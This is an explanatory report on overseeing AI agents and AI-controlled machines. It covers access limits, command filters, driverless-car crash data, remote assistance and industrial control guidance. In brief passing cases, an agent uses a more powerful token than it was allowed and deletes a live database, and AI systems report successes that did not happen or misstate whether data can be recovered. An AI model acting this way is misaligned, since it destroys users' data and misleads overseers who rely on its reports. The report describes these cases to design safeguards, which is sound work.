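*p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*)

Suppose software at the water utility flags a contractor's laptop. A wrong block would cost $200 in lost work, and a real attack would do $20,000 of damage before anyone looked, so blocking is worthwhile if *p* is above about 1%. Now suppose the software flags the account that operators use to control the pumps, just before the evening peak. A wrong block might leave the town short of water, at a cost of $200,000, and a real attack would do $50,000 of damage before anyone looked. In that case, the software should block automatically only if *p* is above 80%.

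If 8% of alerts are real, as in the earlier pump example, the utility should let the software disconnect laptops but not lock the pump account. The software would disconnect about 11 or 12 innocent laptops for every real attack, at a cost of roughly $2,300 to prevent $20,000 of damage. These figures are averages, though. If most of the wrong blocks fall on one contractor who works odd hours, that contractor may start using a colleague's login, which would weaken the utility's security.

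An AI defence that wrongly blocks a user acts directly against that person, who had no chance to object beforehand. An intruder who can't get into the operators' account might also be able to make it look suspicious, so that the defence locks the operators out when they most need access.

Designers have options between an alert and a full block. The software could ask for a second proof of identity, or cut a computer's internet connection while leaving the local pump controls working. A block could also expire after 15 minutes unless an analyst renews it. This limits the harm from a mistaken block, but may let a patient attacker back in if nobody is on duty. Any locked-out operator needs a staffed phone line and a way to run the pumps by hand.

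### Limiting what an agent can do

Most of the protection against accidents comes from ordinary computer security. The principle of least privilege is to give each account only the access its job requires. An agent that clears old logs needs only a token that can delete files in one folder, and the server has to enforce that limit because a rule in a prompt can't enforce it. The agent must also be unable to read other tokens, or it may use a more powerful one, as happened at PocketOS. But each missing permission interrupts the work, so developers in a hurry are tempted to issue one token that gives access to everything. Some cloud services also don't offer narrow enough permissions, which leaves customers little choice but to grant broader access.

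An agent should have its own identity rather than borrow an employee's login. The utility can then see who did what, and can shut off the agent without locking out the employee. Agents still rarely identify themselves reliably outside the organisation. In the index, only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that websites could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify their origin.

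A test environment lets an agent make mistakes on a copy of a system, as long as the copy has no credentials for the live one. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could reach a token that worked in production. An agent that can attack computers needs stronger isolation than one that edits a web page, and the Hugging Face incident shows that even a leading laboratory can fail to isolate an agent properly.

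Backups have to be stored where the agent's account can't delete or overwrite them. The more often an organisation backs up its data, the less it can lose. With working hourly backups, for example, it would lose at most an hour of new bookings to a deletion. Organisations can only confirm that their backups work by restoring one from time to time. Lemkin's experience suggests also writing down the recovery procedure for people to follow, instead of asking the agent that caused the problem.

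A spending limit reduces the harm from bad payments, as a backup does for lost data. It needs to cover totals as well as single purchases, because an agent that may spend $50 at a time can spend $5,000 in a hundred purchases. If a household caps its shopping agent at $200 a day and checks the account once a week, it can lose at most $1,400 before anyone notices. The bank or card issuer should enforce the cap. Similar caps can apply to emails sent, files deleted or computing time bought.

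Logs have to come from the systems that carry out the commands. An agent's own summary can help people navigate the record, but in the espionage campaign the AI reported successes that hadn't happened, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether its user could recover the data. A server's log records the command, the account and the time. The agent shouldn't be able to edit this log, and somebody has to read it. Of the 30 agents in the index, 12 offered users no usage monitoring or only a notice when they reached a limit.

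Actions that no backup or cap can reverse, such as sending a confidential file or deleting the last copy of something, justify an approval step, provided the prompts stay rare. Sometimes a delay can replace the prompt. For example, a storage service could hide a deleted volume for seven days before erasing it, so that a support request could undo a deletion that took nine seconds. When an operator does have to approve an action, the screen should show the exact command and what will be lost. At PocketOS, a prompt reading "Delete volume?" would have told an operator little, but "Delete the live customer database and all of its backups?" might have made the consequences clear.

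## Controlling physical machines on site

When an AI system controls a machine on site, the software that makes the decisions runs in or near that machine, as in a driverless car or a controller on the wall of the pumping station. Its commands usually take effect before anyone could refuse them, so they are direct action. Safety therefore depends mostly on limits that people set before the machine starts.

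### The control loop

Like a thermostat, a controller works in a loop, which it repeats at a fixed rate. A sensor takes a measurement, software uses it to estimate the machine's state, a program or AI model computes a command, and an actuator carries it out. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes this kind of continuous feedback in its definition of the field.

Suppose the station's hilltop tank holds 100 units of water, and a controller sets the inflow once a minute. A minute ago it estimated the level at 94.5. Since then 3 units have flowed in and 2 have flowed out, so the level should be 95.5. The sensor reads 97.5, but incoming water makes the surface slosh, so the software moves its estimate only a quarter of the way from the prediction to the reading:

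95.5 + 0.25 × (97.5 − 95.5) = 96

The AI then chooses an inflow for the next minute, the pump's motor changes speed, and the cycle starts again.

The weight of a quarter is a compromise, because a higher weight would make the pump respond to every ripple and a lower one would make the controller slow to register a real change. If a burst main suddenly takes 8 units out of the tank, an estimate with this weight falls by 2 units in the first minute and by about 6 within five minutes.

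### What differs from acting on computers

A half-minute delay by a coding agent usually just keeps its user waiting, but when a controller is late, the previous command stays in force. With an inflow of 10 and an outflow of 2, the tank gains 8 units a minute, so a half-minute delay adds 4 units, which is all the space left at a level of 96. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial systems, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. One solution is to use a slow model to choose the night's target level and a conventional controller to hold the tank to it minute by minute.

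Commands also wear out the equipment. Starting a large motor a thousand times damages it, while changing a database setting that often does little harm. A controller that corrects every small change in a liquid level might hold the level perfectly but ruin the pump. To reduce this wear, engineers often add a dead band, a range within which the controller does nothing, such as 2 units either side of the target.

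As parts wear, the same command starts to have a different effect. A worn pump might deliver 8 units when the software commands 10. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists sensor failures, hardware wear and software defects as weaknesses that can cause unsafe behaviour without any attacker. An AI controller that once worked well can therefore start giving the wrong commands, even though nobody has changed its software.

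Many physical effects also can't be undone. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blocked message in a software system has no lasting effect, while a robot that has dropped an object or hit somebody can't undo the action. Even stopping can be dangerous. A paused program can wait for hours, but a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step falls over, and a car that freezes on a railway crossing would be safer if it kept moving. Designers have to work out which state is safe for each machine and how long the machine takes to reach it.

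### A filter on the AI's commands

Safe operating limits are bounds on a machine's state or commands, and something other than the AI enforces them. A filter between the AI and the actuator can enforce them by predicting the effect of each command. If the next state would be safe, the filter passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that keeps the next state safe.

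For the tank, the prediction is simple:

next level = level + inflow − outflow

The level is 96 and the outflow is 2. The AI sends a command for an inflow of 10, which would bring the level to 104, or 4 units more than the tank holds. The largest safe inflow is 100 − 96 + 2 = 6, so the filter sends 6 to the pump, and the tank is full at the end of the minute. If the command had been for 3, the filter would have passed it on. The calculation doesn't depend on how the AI produced the command, so the utility can replace the model without rewriting the filter.

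The filter also has to allow for how quickly the pump can slow down. Suppose the pump can reduce its inflow by only 3 units each minute. The level is 86, the inflow is already 10, and the AI asks to keep the inflow at 10. A filter that looks one minute ahead approves this, because the level will reach only 94. But approving the command makes an overflow unavoidable, because even if the pump then slows down as fast as it can, to 7 and then 4, the level rises to 99 and then 101.

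A better filter checks that a safe series of commands will still exist after the next step. Control barrier functions, an established technique in robotics, do this by limiting how fast a machine may approach a boundary. One such rule might let the level rise by at most half of the remaining distance each minute. At 96 it could rise by only 2, so the filter would allow an inflow of 4 instead of 6. Engineers have to choose a fraction that suits the pump. Qin and colleagues also trace the idea of outside control to the Simplex architecture, in which a thoroughly verified controller can override one that performs better but is less verified.

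An AI system whose commands pass through a filter is still acting directly, because no person sees each command and can refuse it. An engineer set the limit of 100 once, perhaps years ago, and doesn't see the commands it allows.

### When the sensor or the model is wrong

The filter protects the tank only as far as its measurements and its model of the tank are accurate. In each of these cases, the true level is 96, the AI requests 10, and the filter works as its designer intended.

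| Error | Inflow the filter allows | True level a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads 93 | 9 | 103 |
| Someone has closed a valve, so the outflow is 0 instead of 2 | 6 | 102 |
| The pump delivers a fifth more than the command | 6 | 101.2 |

A safety margin helps with small errors. If the filter treats 95 as full, it can absorb errors totaling up to 5 units, but the town then has less water in reserve for a fire. No reasonable margin helps if the sensor jams at 60. The filter would then calculate every minute that an inflow of 42 is safe, even while the tank overflowed.

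The best protection against a jammed sensor is a device that doesn't rely on that sensor, such as a float switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers using non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment. A float switch can jam too, so somebody has to lift it by hand now and then to check that the pump stops.

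A filter also covers only the dangers its designers thought of. A maximum fill level does not stop the AI from running the tank dry. The filter can also hide a failing AI, since the tank may look normal while the filter corrects 300 bad commands a night. Operators therefore need a record of how often the filter corrects commands.

Checking a command beforehand isn't enough if conditions change while the machine is carrying it out. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, Qin and colleagues tested a separate software layer that checks a robot agent's actions in advance and then monitors them. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that check actions in advance did equally well. Only this layer could also detect problems during an action, and it found 61.3% of them. When conditions drifted, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100%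 to 22.2%. That failure rate is still high, and simulated robots don't suffer mechanical wear.

### What security agencies advise for industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published guidance that distinguishes more "passive" AI systems from "active" ones. A passive system makes recommendations, which the plant can put through its existing change management procedure, where engineers review, approve and record changes. An active system influences control directly, and the agencies urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI updates the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person must step in.

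This is close to the distinction between indirect and direct action, provided that change management gives somebody a real chance to say no.

The agencies also advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. A workable reading is that a person approves new targets, limits and control logic, and conventional automation issues the fast commands within them. The agencies can't sensibly mean that a person should approve every command, because an operator could approve one inflow a minute for an hour but not all night, and nobody could approve fifty commands a second.

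Sharma and Pursiainen would allow AI to act with no person in the loop where people are physically too slow, for instance to balance loads on a power grid within milliseconds, as long as the design ensures safety. They would require a person's approval to restore service after an outage, where there is more time and an error could do great harm. Their position is compatible with that of the agencies, which say "limit" rather than "forbid", though the agencies are more suspicious. Both positions rest on expert judgement, and neither source compares accident rates with and without a person in the loop.

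For any process that uses AI, the agencies want a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should set thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety standards. Their emergency procedures should also cover AI failures, including how to bypass or replace the system. At the pumping station, an older rule that starts and stops the pump could take over if the AI misses three commands in a row or if the filter has corrected ten of the last sixty commands. The switch has to come early enough for the fallback to work, because at a level of 99, with the pump at full speed and slow to respond, no controller can prevent an overflow.

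Manual control is a fallback only if staff can still do it. In their guidance, which is voluntary for utilities, the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills for it. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including what they can see and hear. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because these models can invent plausible but false data.

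### How often driverless cars crash

Driverless cars provide the best evidence on AI that controls machines among the public. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat, though remote staff can assist them. It compares their crash rates with those of human-driven vehicles in the same areas, based on police reports and state mileage data. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

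The study is part of Waymo's own safety research, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and submitted to a journal, provides one. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places, excluding freeways. During those years Waymo had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often didn't report theirs to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read a description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. The table shows crashes per million miles.

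| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two Waymo crashes. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than human drivers did, which could have distorted the total. But Waymo's rate is still about 67% lower when the human rates are weighted by where Waymo drove.

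Waymo regularly updates its crash data, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58). For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

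The comparison has several limits. Teoh and colleagues could not match the two groups by time of day, or by type of road beyond excluding freeways. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets. The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person can drive.

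Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Jang (2026) estimated the effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using federal reports on several companies' driverless cars. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This affects the share of crashes that injure someone but doesn't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes.

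Deaths are still too rare for the independent study to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of recording none.

The good results also come from one company, Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for its competitors, which publish little or no mileage data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human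 driver. The tests were designed to find dangerous situations, unlike ordinary driving, so the exact multiple matters less than how much two "driverless" systems can differ.

### Robots run by general-purpose models

A driverless car does one job, but developers are also building robots on general-purpose models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" and produce the movements. There is no comparable public record of how often these robots fail, per hour or per task, across real workplaces and homes, so their present reliability is unknown. *Physical AI*, published in October 2026, emphasizes reliability, real-time operation and the transfer of skills from simulation to real machines among the problems the field still has to solve.

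A video of a robot clearing a table is weak evidence that the robot can do it reliably, because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose clearing the table takes 20 steps and a failure at any step spoils the job. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of its attempts. At 99% per step it will finish 82%, and at 99.9% it will finish 98%. A robot that can notice a dropped fork and pick it up will do better than this, but it can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a glass.

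Short trials can't establish high reliability either. If a robot makes 100 grasps without dropping anything, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. At 1,000 grasps a day in a warehouse, that would be 30 drops a day. To show with the same confidence that it drops fewer than one object in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 grasps in a row without a drop, on the kinds of object it will handle.

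A robot can also carry out a harmful instruction flawlessly, and counting successful grasps doesn't measure whether it refuses such instructions. Qin and colleagues cite SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for household robot agents in which the most cautious system refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. The benchmark tests planning in simulation and predates today's models, so the figure may well have improved.

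Safe operating limits are harder to write for such a robot than for a tank. A filter can cap the speed of its arm and the force of its grip, and keep it out of areas where people walk. Those limits would prevent many injuries whatever the model does. But they would not stop the robot from pouring bleach into a kettle, because it can do that while moving slowly, gripping gently and staying in the kitchen. To block that command, the filter would have to recognise the bleach and the kettle and predict what somebody will do with the water, which requires much of the same fallible AI that the filter is meant to check.

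## Controlling physical machines from a distance

If the utility moves the pump's AI controller from the station's wall to a data centre, every reading and command must cross a network. Messages can arrive late or not at all, an intruder can forge them, and one system can send the same wrong command to hundreds of machines.

### What delay does to control

If a remote controller's command to brake takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, a car driving at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) travels 4.5 metres further before it starts to brake. The controller also sees the road late, because the camera images have to cross the network too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven US driverless-car companies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives one company's average delays as 300 milliseconds from car to staff and 80 milliseconds back. At 15 metres a second, the car covers 5.7 metres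 during those two delays. If the person takes a second to react, the car travels another 15 metres.

Delay also makes feedback less stable. Suppose a remote controller has to raise the tank's level from 72 units to 80. It can add or drain any amount each minute, but its readings are a minute old. The table shows the level if the controller corrects the whole measured error, or only half of it.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
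|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the whole error | 72 | 80 | 88 | 88 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Corrects half the error | 72 | 76 | 80 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 |

A full correction based on current readings would bring the level to 80 in one minute and keep it there, but with old readings the level swings between 72 and 88 indefinitely. Halving the correction stops the swings, but the controller then responds more slowly to a burst main.

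A delay matters more when the machine can change a lot in the meantime. In 0.3 seconds, a tank that gains 8 units a minute gains only 0.04 units, while a robot arm moving at a metre a second travels 30 centimetres, which is enough to hit someone. Engineers therefore usually run fast control loops at the machine and leave only slower choices, like the tank's nightly target, to the distant system. Google divided the work similarly when it used a cloud-based system to control cooling in its data centres.

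### When the link fails

A machine can't distinguish a broken link from a controller that has no new commands unless the controller also sends a regular signal. A pump might receive this signal every second and restart a timer each time. If the timer reaches five seconds, the pump enters the state its designers chose for a lost link.

If the pump continued with its last command, a tank at 80 with an inflow of 10 and an outflow of 2 would overflow after two and a half minutes. Stopping the pump would prevent the overflow but could leave the town without water by morning. It's better to hand control to the station's older start-stop rule, which might start the pump at 60 and stop it at 90.

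The time limit is also a compromise. A short one interrupts work whenever the network briefly drops, but a long one leaves the machine uncontrolled for longer. With a five-second limit, a remotely driven car could travel 75 metres with nobody steering. Each command also needs an expiry time, because old commands may be delivered when the link returns. An order to run a pump at full speed might arrive after ten minutes in a queue, when the tank is already full.

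Several of the companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. The office notes that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

### The Model Hardware Standard

A language model adds its own delay, because it can take seconds to reason about each step. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting AI agents to equipment such as microscopes and robot arms, offers a way to avoid this delay. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia research campus in the US, and Anthropic opened it to a first group of labs and manufacturers in August 2026.

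Each device gets a driver, a piece of software that translates between the computer and the device. The driver accepts simple commands such as "read", which might get a temperature, and "write", which might set one. The device's owner can use ordinary language to add facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

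The agent can send commands one by one, or combine them in a script that runs without the model reasoning at each step. In one test, Claude moved a laser slightly, checked through a camera where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command. People can read such a script before it runs, which they can't do when the model chooses each command as it goes.

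If the owner enters a wrong limit, such as a maximum of 90 °C for a device that fails at 60 °C, the agent can ruin the device without breaking any rule.

### What the pilots found

The most detailed results are in QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026). QuEra builds quantum computers, whose lasers must stay locked to an exact frequency. Vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock, and an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. Claude developed a recovery script by trying fixes on a live test laser. The finished script restored the lock in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of fault. It took between 0.9 and about 14 seconds, and never reported success when it had failed.

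Four specialists had earlier written a script that worked 58% of the time and took 150 seconds, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*. Digital Trends says the specialists spent months on it, but QuEra says they spent two to three weeks.

The 99.3% is the success rate of an ordinary script, which runs without an AI model and supervises a separate feedback loop that corrects the laser within microseconds. The result is good evidence that a model can write control software, but weak evidence that it can safely control a machine live. The comparison with the older script also doesn't isolate the model's skill. QuEra calls the live test laser the pilot's biggest enabler, and engineers with hundreds of overnight trials might also have improved on the older script's 58%.

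Engineers induced the faults in the 700 trials, but the laser also lost its frequency on its own 43 times during the pilot. It recovered automatically every time, but 43 recoveries are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 7%.

In a second task, the model did stay involved. Claude tuned twelve settings that affect how steadily the laser holds its lock, testing about 12,500 combinations. Before tuning, the lock dropped 1.6 times an hour when unattended, and afterwards it held throughout a test of about 19 hours. Measurements from an instrument that Claude couldn't influence showed that Claude's settings matched a specialist's and removed a source of noise the specialist had missed.

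noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a software firm's review of the pilots, adds that Claude often paused for approval before steps it judged slightly risky, so some experiments stood idle all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was too bold. But an approval step at 3 a.m. in an empty building is really a decision to wait until morning, and some machines can't wait safely.

The biotechnology company Genentech had Claude coordinate a pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate reader to measure the protein in samples. Some of the liquids foamed, and the bubbles caused errors. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, reports that Claude at first treated the errors as software failures and kept retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred up the liquid and produced more foam. People had to explain that the fault was physical and that Claude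 should move to a clean well and mix less.

Retrying a failed web request usually does no harm, but repeating a pipetting step changes the sample. As with the household robot and the bleach, limits on speed or position wouldn't necessarily have helped.

The only published safety test comes from Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers set up six faults, including a missing plate, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before anything moved. Six is a small sample, and a system that blocks only 61% of such faults would still block all six about one time in twenty. The test also covered only devices that were unreachable from the start, and did not include a connection that fails while the arm is holding a plate over someone's hand.

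All these results come from organisations that took part in the preview, and none of the pilots measured how well the system resists intruders. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details of how the standard authenticates agents, restricts their permissions, protects the drivers from tampering or logs commands. QuEra says MHS enforces limits and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. This is the right design, but in late August outsiders had no public specification to check QuEra's claim against.

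### When a person advises the car

Remote assistance for driverless cars reverses the usual roles, because a person advises and the AI decides. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote staff neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A car sends a question, a staff member answers, and the car can use or reject the answer. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. This delay matters little to a car waiting at a junction if the scene hasn't changed when the answer arrives.

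Driving the car is still direct action by the AI, so the main protection against bad advice is the car's ability to reject it. This protection failed in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

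All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites this case as a reason to doubt this. A car that requests advice because its software is uncertain presumably has little basis for rejecting the answer. When a wrong "No" could kill a child, a safer rule would keep the car stopped until its own sensors also indicate that the stop arms have folded.

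Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing half its remote staff abroad without requiring US driving licences. That may be a fair concern, but it doesn't explain the Austin mistake, because the agent was in Michigan.

Some remote staff can move a car as well as give advice. Tesla's can drive one at up to 10 mph. At that speed, it covers only 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. Waymo's staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, but the company told Congress they had never done so on US roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

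### Too many machines at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43. If each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent has about 22 minutes of work per hour. If something makes every car ask six questions an hour, the agent has 129 minutes of work per hour, and the queue grows until the questions stop.

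On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

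The power cut affected many cars at once, so an average hour was a poor guide to how many staff Waymo needed. The stalled cars also blocked one another. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Outsiders can't do the staffing calculation with real figures, because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars signal for help. There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey's office announced plans for a bill with rules on delay, staff qualifications and reporting.

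### Stuxnet and forged commands

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. It wasn't AI, and its makers had no authorised access to the machines. It could spread on USB sticks, so it could reach equipment with no internet connection. At the plant, it changed the centrifuges' speed by altering the programs in the industrial controllers that ran them. While interfering with the machines, one version also showed operators normal readings recorded earlier.

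Stuxnet could run without a live connection to its makers, so a lost-link state would not have stopped it. Checking who sent each command would not have been enough either, because the false commands came from the plant's own controllers. An intruder who can rewrite a controller can also change any safety limit stored in it. An AI system with stolen access could exploit the same weaknesses. It could perhaps also adapt to an unfamiliar plant, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to design it for particular equipment.

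### Oversight for remote control

Every command should carry a cryptographic signature, so that the machine can verify who sent it, and a serial number, so that the machine can reject an "open the valve" command that an intruder has recorded and sent again. A signature doesn't prove that the command is sensible, because an authorised agent can sign a mistaken command or one that somebody tricked it into sending.

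The machine therefore needs its own limits, as with the filter on the tank. At least one of them, such as the limit set by the float switch, should be impossible to change over the network, so that anyone who wants to raise it has to go to the station.

People near the machine also need a stop button that works without the network. A lab technician may see a robot arm heading for a colleague before any camera detects it. The button should cut power to the motors directly, or trigger a safe local stop if cutting power would make the machine drop a load. Staff should test the button and occasionally unplug the network cable to check that the machine enters its lost-link state.

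The organisation should cap the number of machines per controller based on the worst plausible hour. In the example above, an agent working the full hour could handle only 20 cars during a power cut, not 43. If a company can't afford that many staff, it has to make cars that request help less often or can wait where they do no harm.

A cap matters for the AI too, even though it doesn't get tired. If one system runs 200 pumping stations and a faulty update reaches them all on the same night, the utility will need 200 crews to run the pumps by hand. The utility could instead update one station, wait a week, and then update ten, never updating more stations at once than its crews can operate manually.

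## Whether advice is safer than direct action

An agent that could only give advice would not have deleted PocketOS's database, because somebody at the company would first have had to run the command. Cases like this are the main reason for keeping AI systems to advice: a harmful output does nothing until a person acts on it, and a careful person won't. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The person can tell good advice from bad.
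- The person has the time and freedom to refuse.
- The person is the only route by which the system affects the world.
- The person can refuse, or do nothing, at little cost.

A program that prepares a tax return but can't file it nearly meets all four conditions. An accountant has weeks to check its figures against the receipts and can still do the return by hand if the figures look wrong.

In most jobs the premises hold only partly, so an organisation has to compare what it gains from involving a person with what it pays. Let *b* be the share of outputs that would do harm, *H* the average harm, and *d* the share of harmful outputs that the person would stop. Let *c* be the average cost of involving the person, including their time, the delay and any good advice they fail to follow. Advice is then the better arrangement when

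*bdH* > *c*

Suppose 1% of the pumping station's proposed schedules would do harm, at an average cost of $100,000, and the operator stops 30% of those. Review then prevents an average of $300 of harm per schedule, which is well worth $50 of the operator's time. If a filter on the pump's commands limits the harm from a bad schedule to $5,000, review prevents at most $15 of harm per schedule, which is less than it costs. Operating limits such as this filter can therefore replace some human review.

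### Testing the premises

The trials with planted errors showed that even trained doctors often follow bad advice. The accuracy formula for a person and system together also implies that a reviewer has more trouble improving on a system as it gets better. People can also reject excellent advice because it looks wrong. In 2016 Google tested an AI system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. Jim Gao, who led the project, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that he and the plant's operators thought "There's no way this is right." They tried the recommendations anyway, and energy use fell sharply.

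Gao's team judged the advice by its results because they couldn't tell whether it was good by reading it. They could take that risk because the recommendations stayed within the plant's usual limits and a poor setting would only have wasted some electricity. Nobody can test a recommendation to bomb a building this way, because a bombing can't be undone.

People who review an AI's advice also often have little time or freedom to refuse it. Critics say reviewers using the targeting software in the Iran war had very little time per target. A clerk who must justify every override to a manager is less free to refuse, even with enough time.

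An AI adviser rarely affects the world only through the person it advises. Its web searches can disclose a secret, its arguments can persuade the person who is supposed to check them, and its published forecast of a water shortage can cause one. Software that reads only a pump's sensors and writes only to one operator's screen comes much closer to acting only through a person than a chatbot with a browser does.

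The harm that refusing advice can cause gets the least attention. When a person ignores advice, the situation continues as it was, so advice is safe only where doing nothing is safe. An accountant can set aside a doubtful tax return, but a pilot in a dive has to act before the plane hits the ground. Following advice also takes work, so people stop following it when they get too much.

### Google's cooling, from advice to control

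The 2016 system used neural networks trained on the data centre's past sensor readings. Some predicted energy use, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the recommendations would not break operating limits. Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

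Two years later Google let the AI control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and had asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Gao remembers them tiring of checking their email every 15 minutes for the AI's next instruction. The new system sent commands every five minutes.

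The system acted directly, but with eight safeguards. Before sending a command, the AI discarded options in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. A local controller at the data centre then checked the command against its own limits. Other safeguards included continuous monitoring, an automatic switch to a neutral state if the system broke a limit, and a smooth handover so that the equipment didn't change speed suddenly. Operators could switch from AI control to the older rule-based automation at any time.

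Gamble and Gao reported savings of about 30%. The two figures aren't comparable, so we can't conclude from them that advice saved more than direct control.

| | Recommendations, 2016 | Direct control, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | Up to 40% | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy per ton of cooling |
| Compared with | The same site with the AI switched off | Performance before AI control |
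| Sites | A live data centre | Several data centres |
| Range of settings | The operators' existing limits | A deliberately narrower range |

Narrower limits would have reduced the 2018 savings, while more training data would have increased them. The size of a saving also depends on the measure used, as the 40% saving in cooling energy was a 15% saving in the data centre's total overhead, which also includes electrical losses. A fair comparison would run the same model within the same limits, with operators entering the settings on some days and software on others. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what other data centres can achieve, and notes that the industry still cites the 2016 result.

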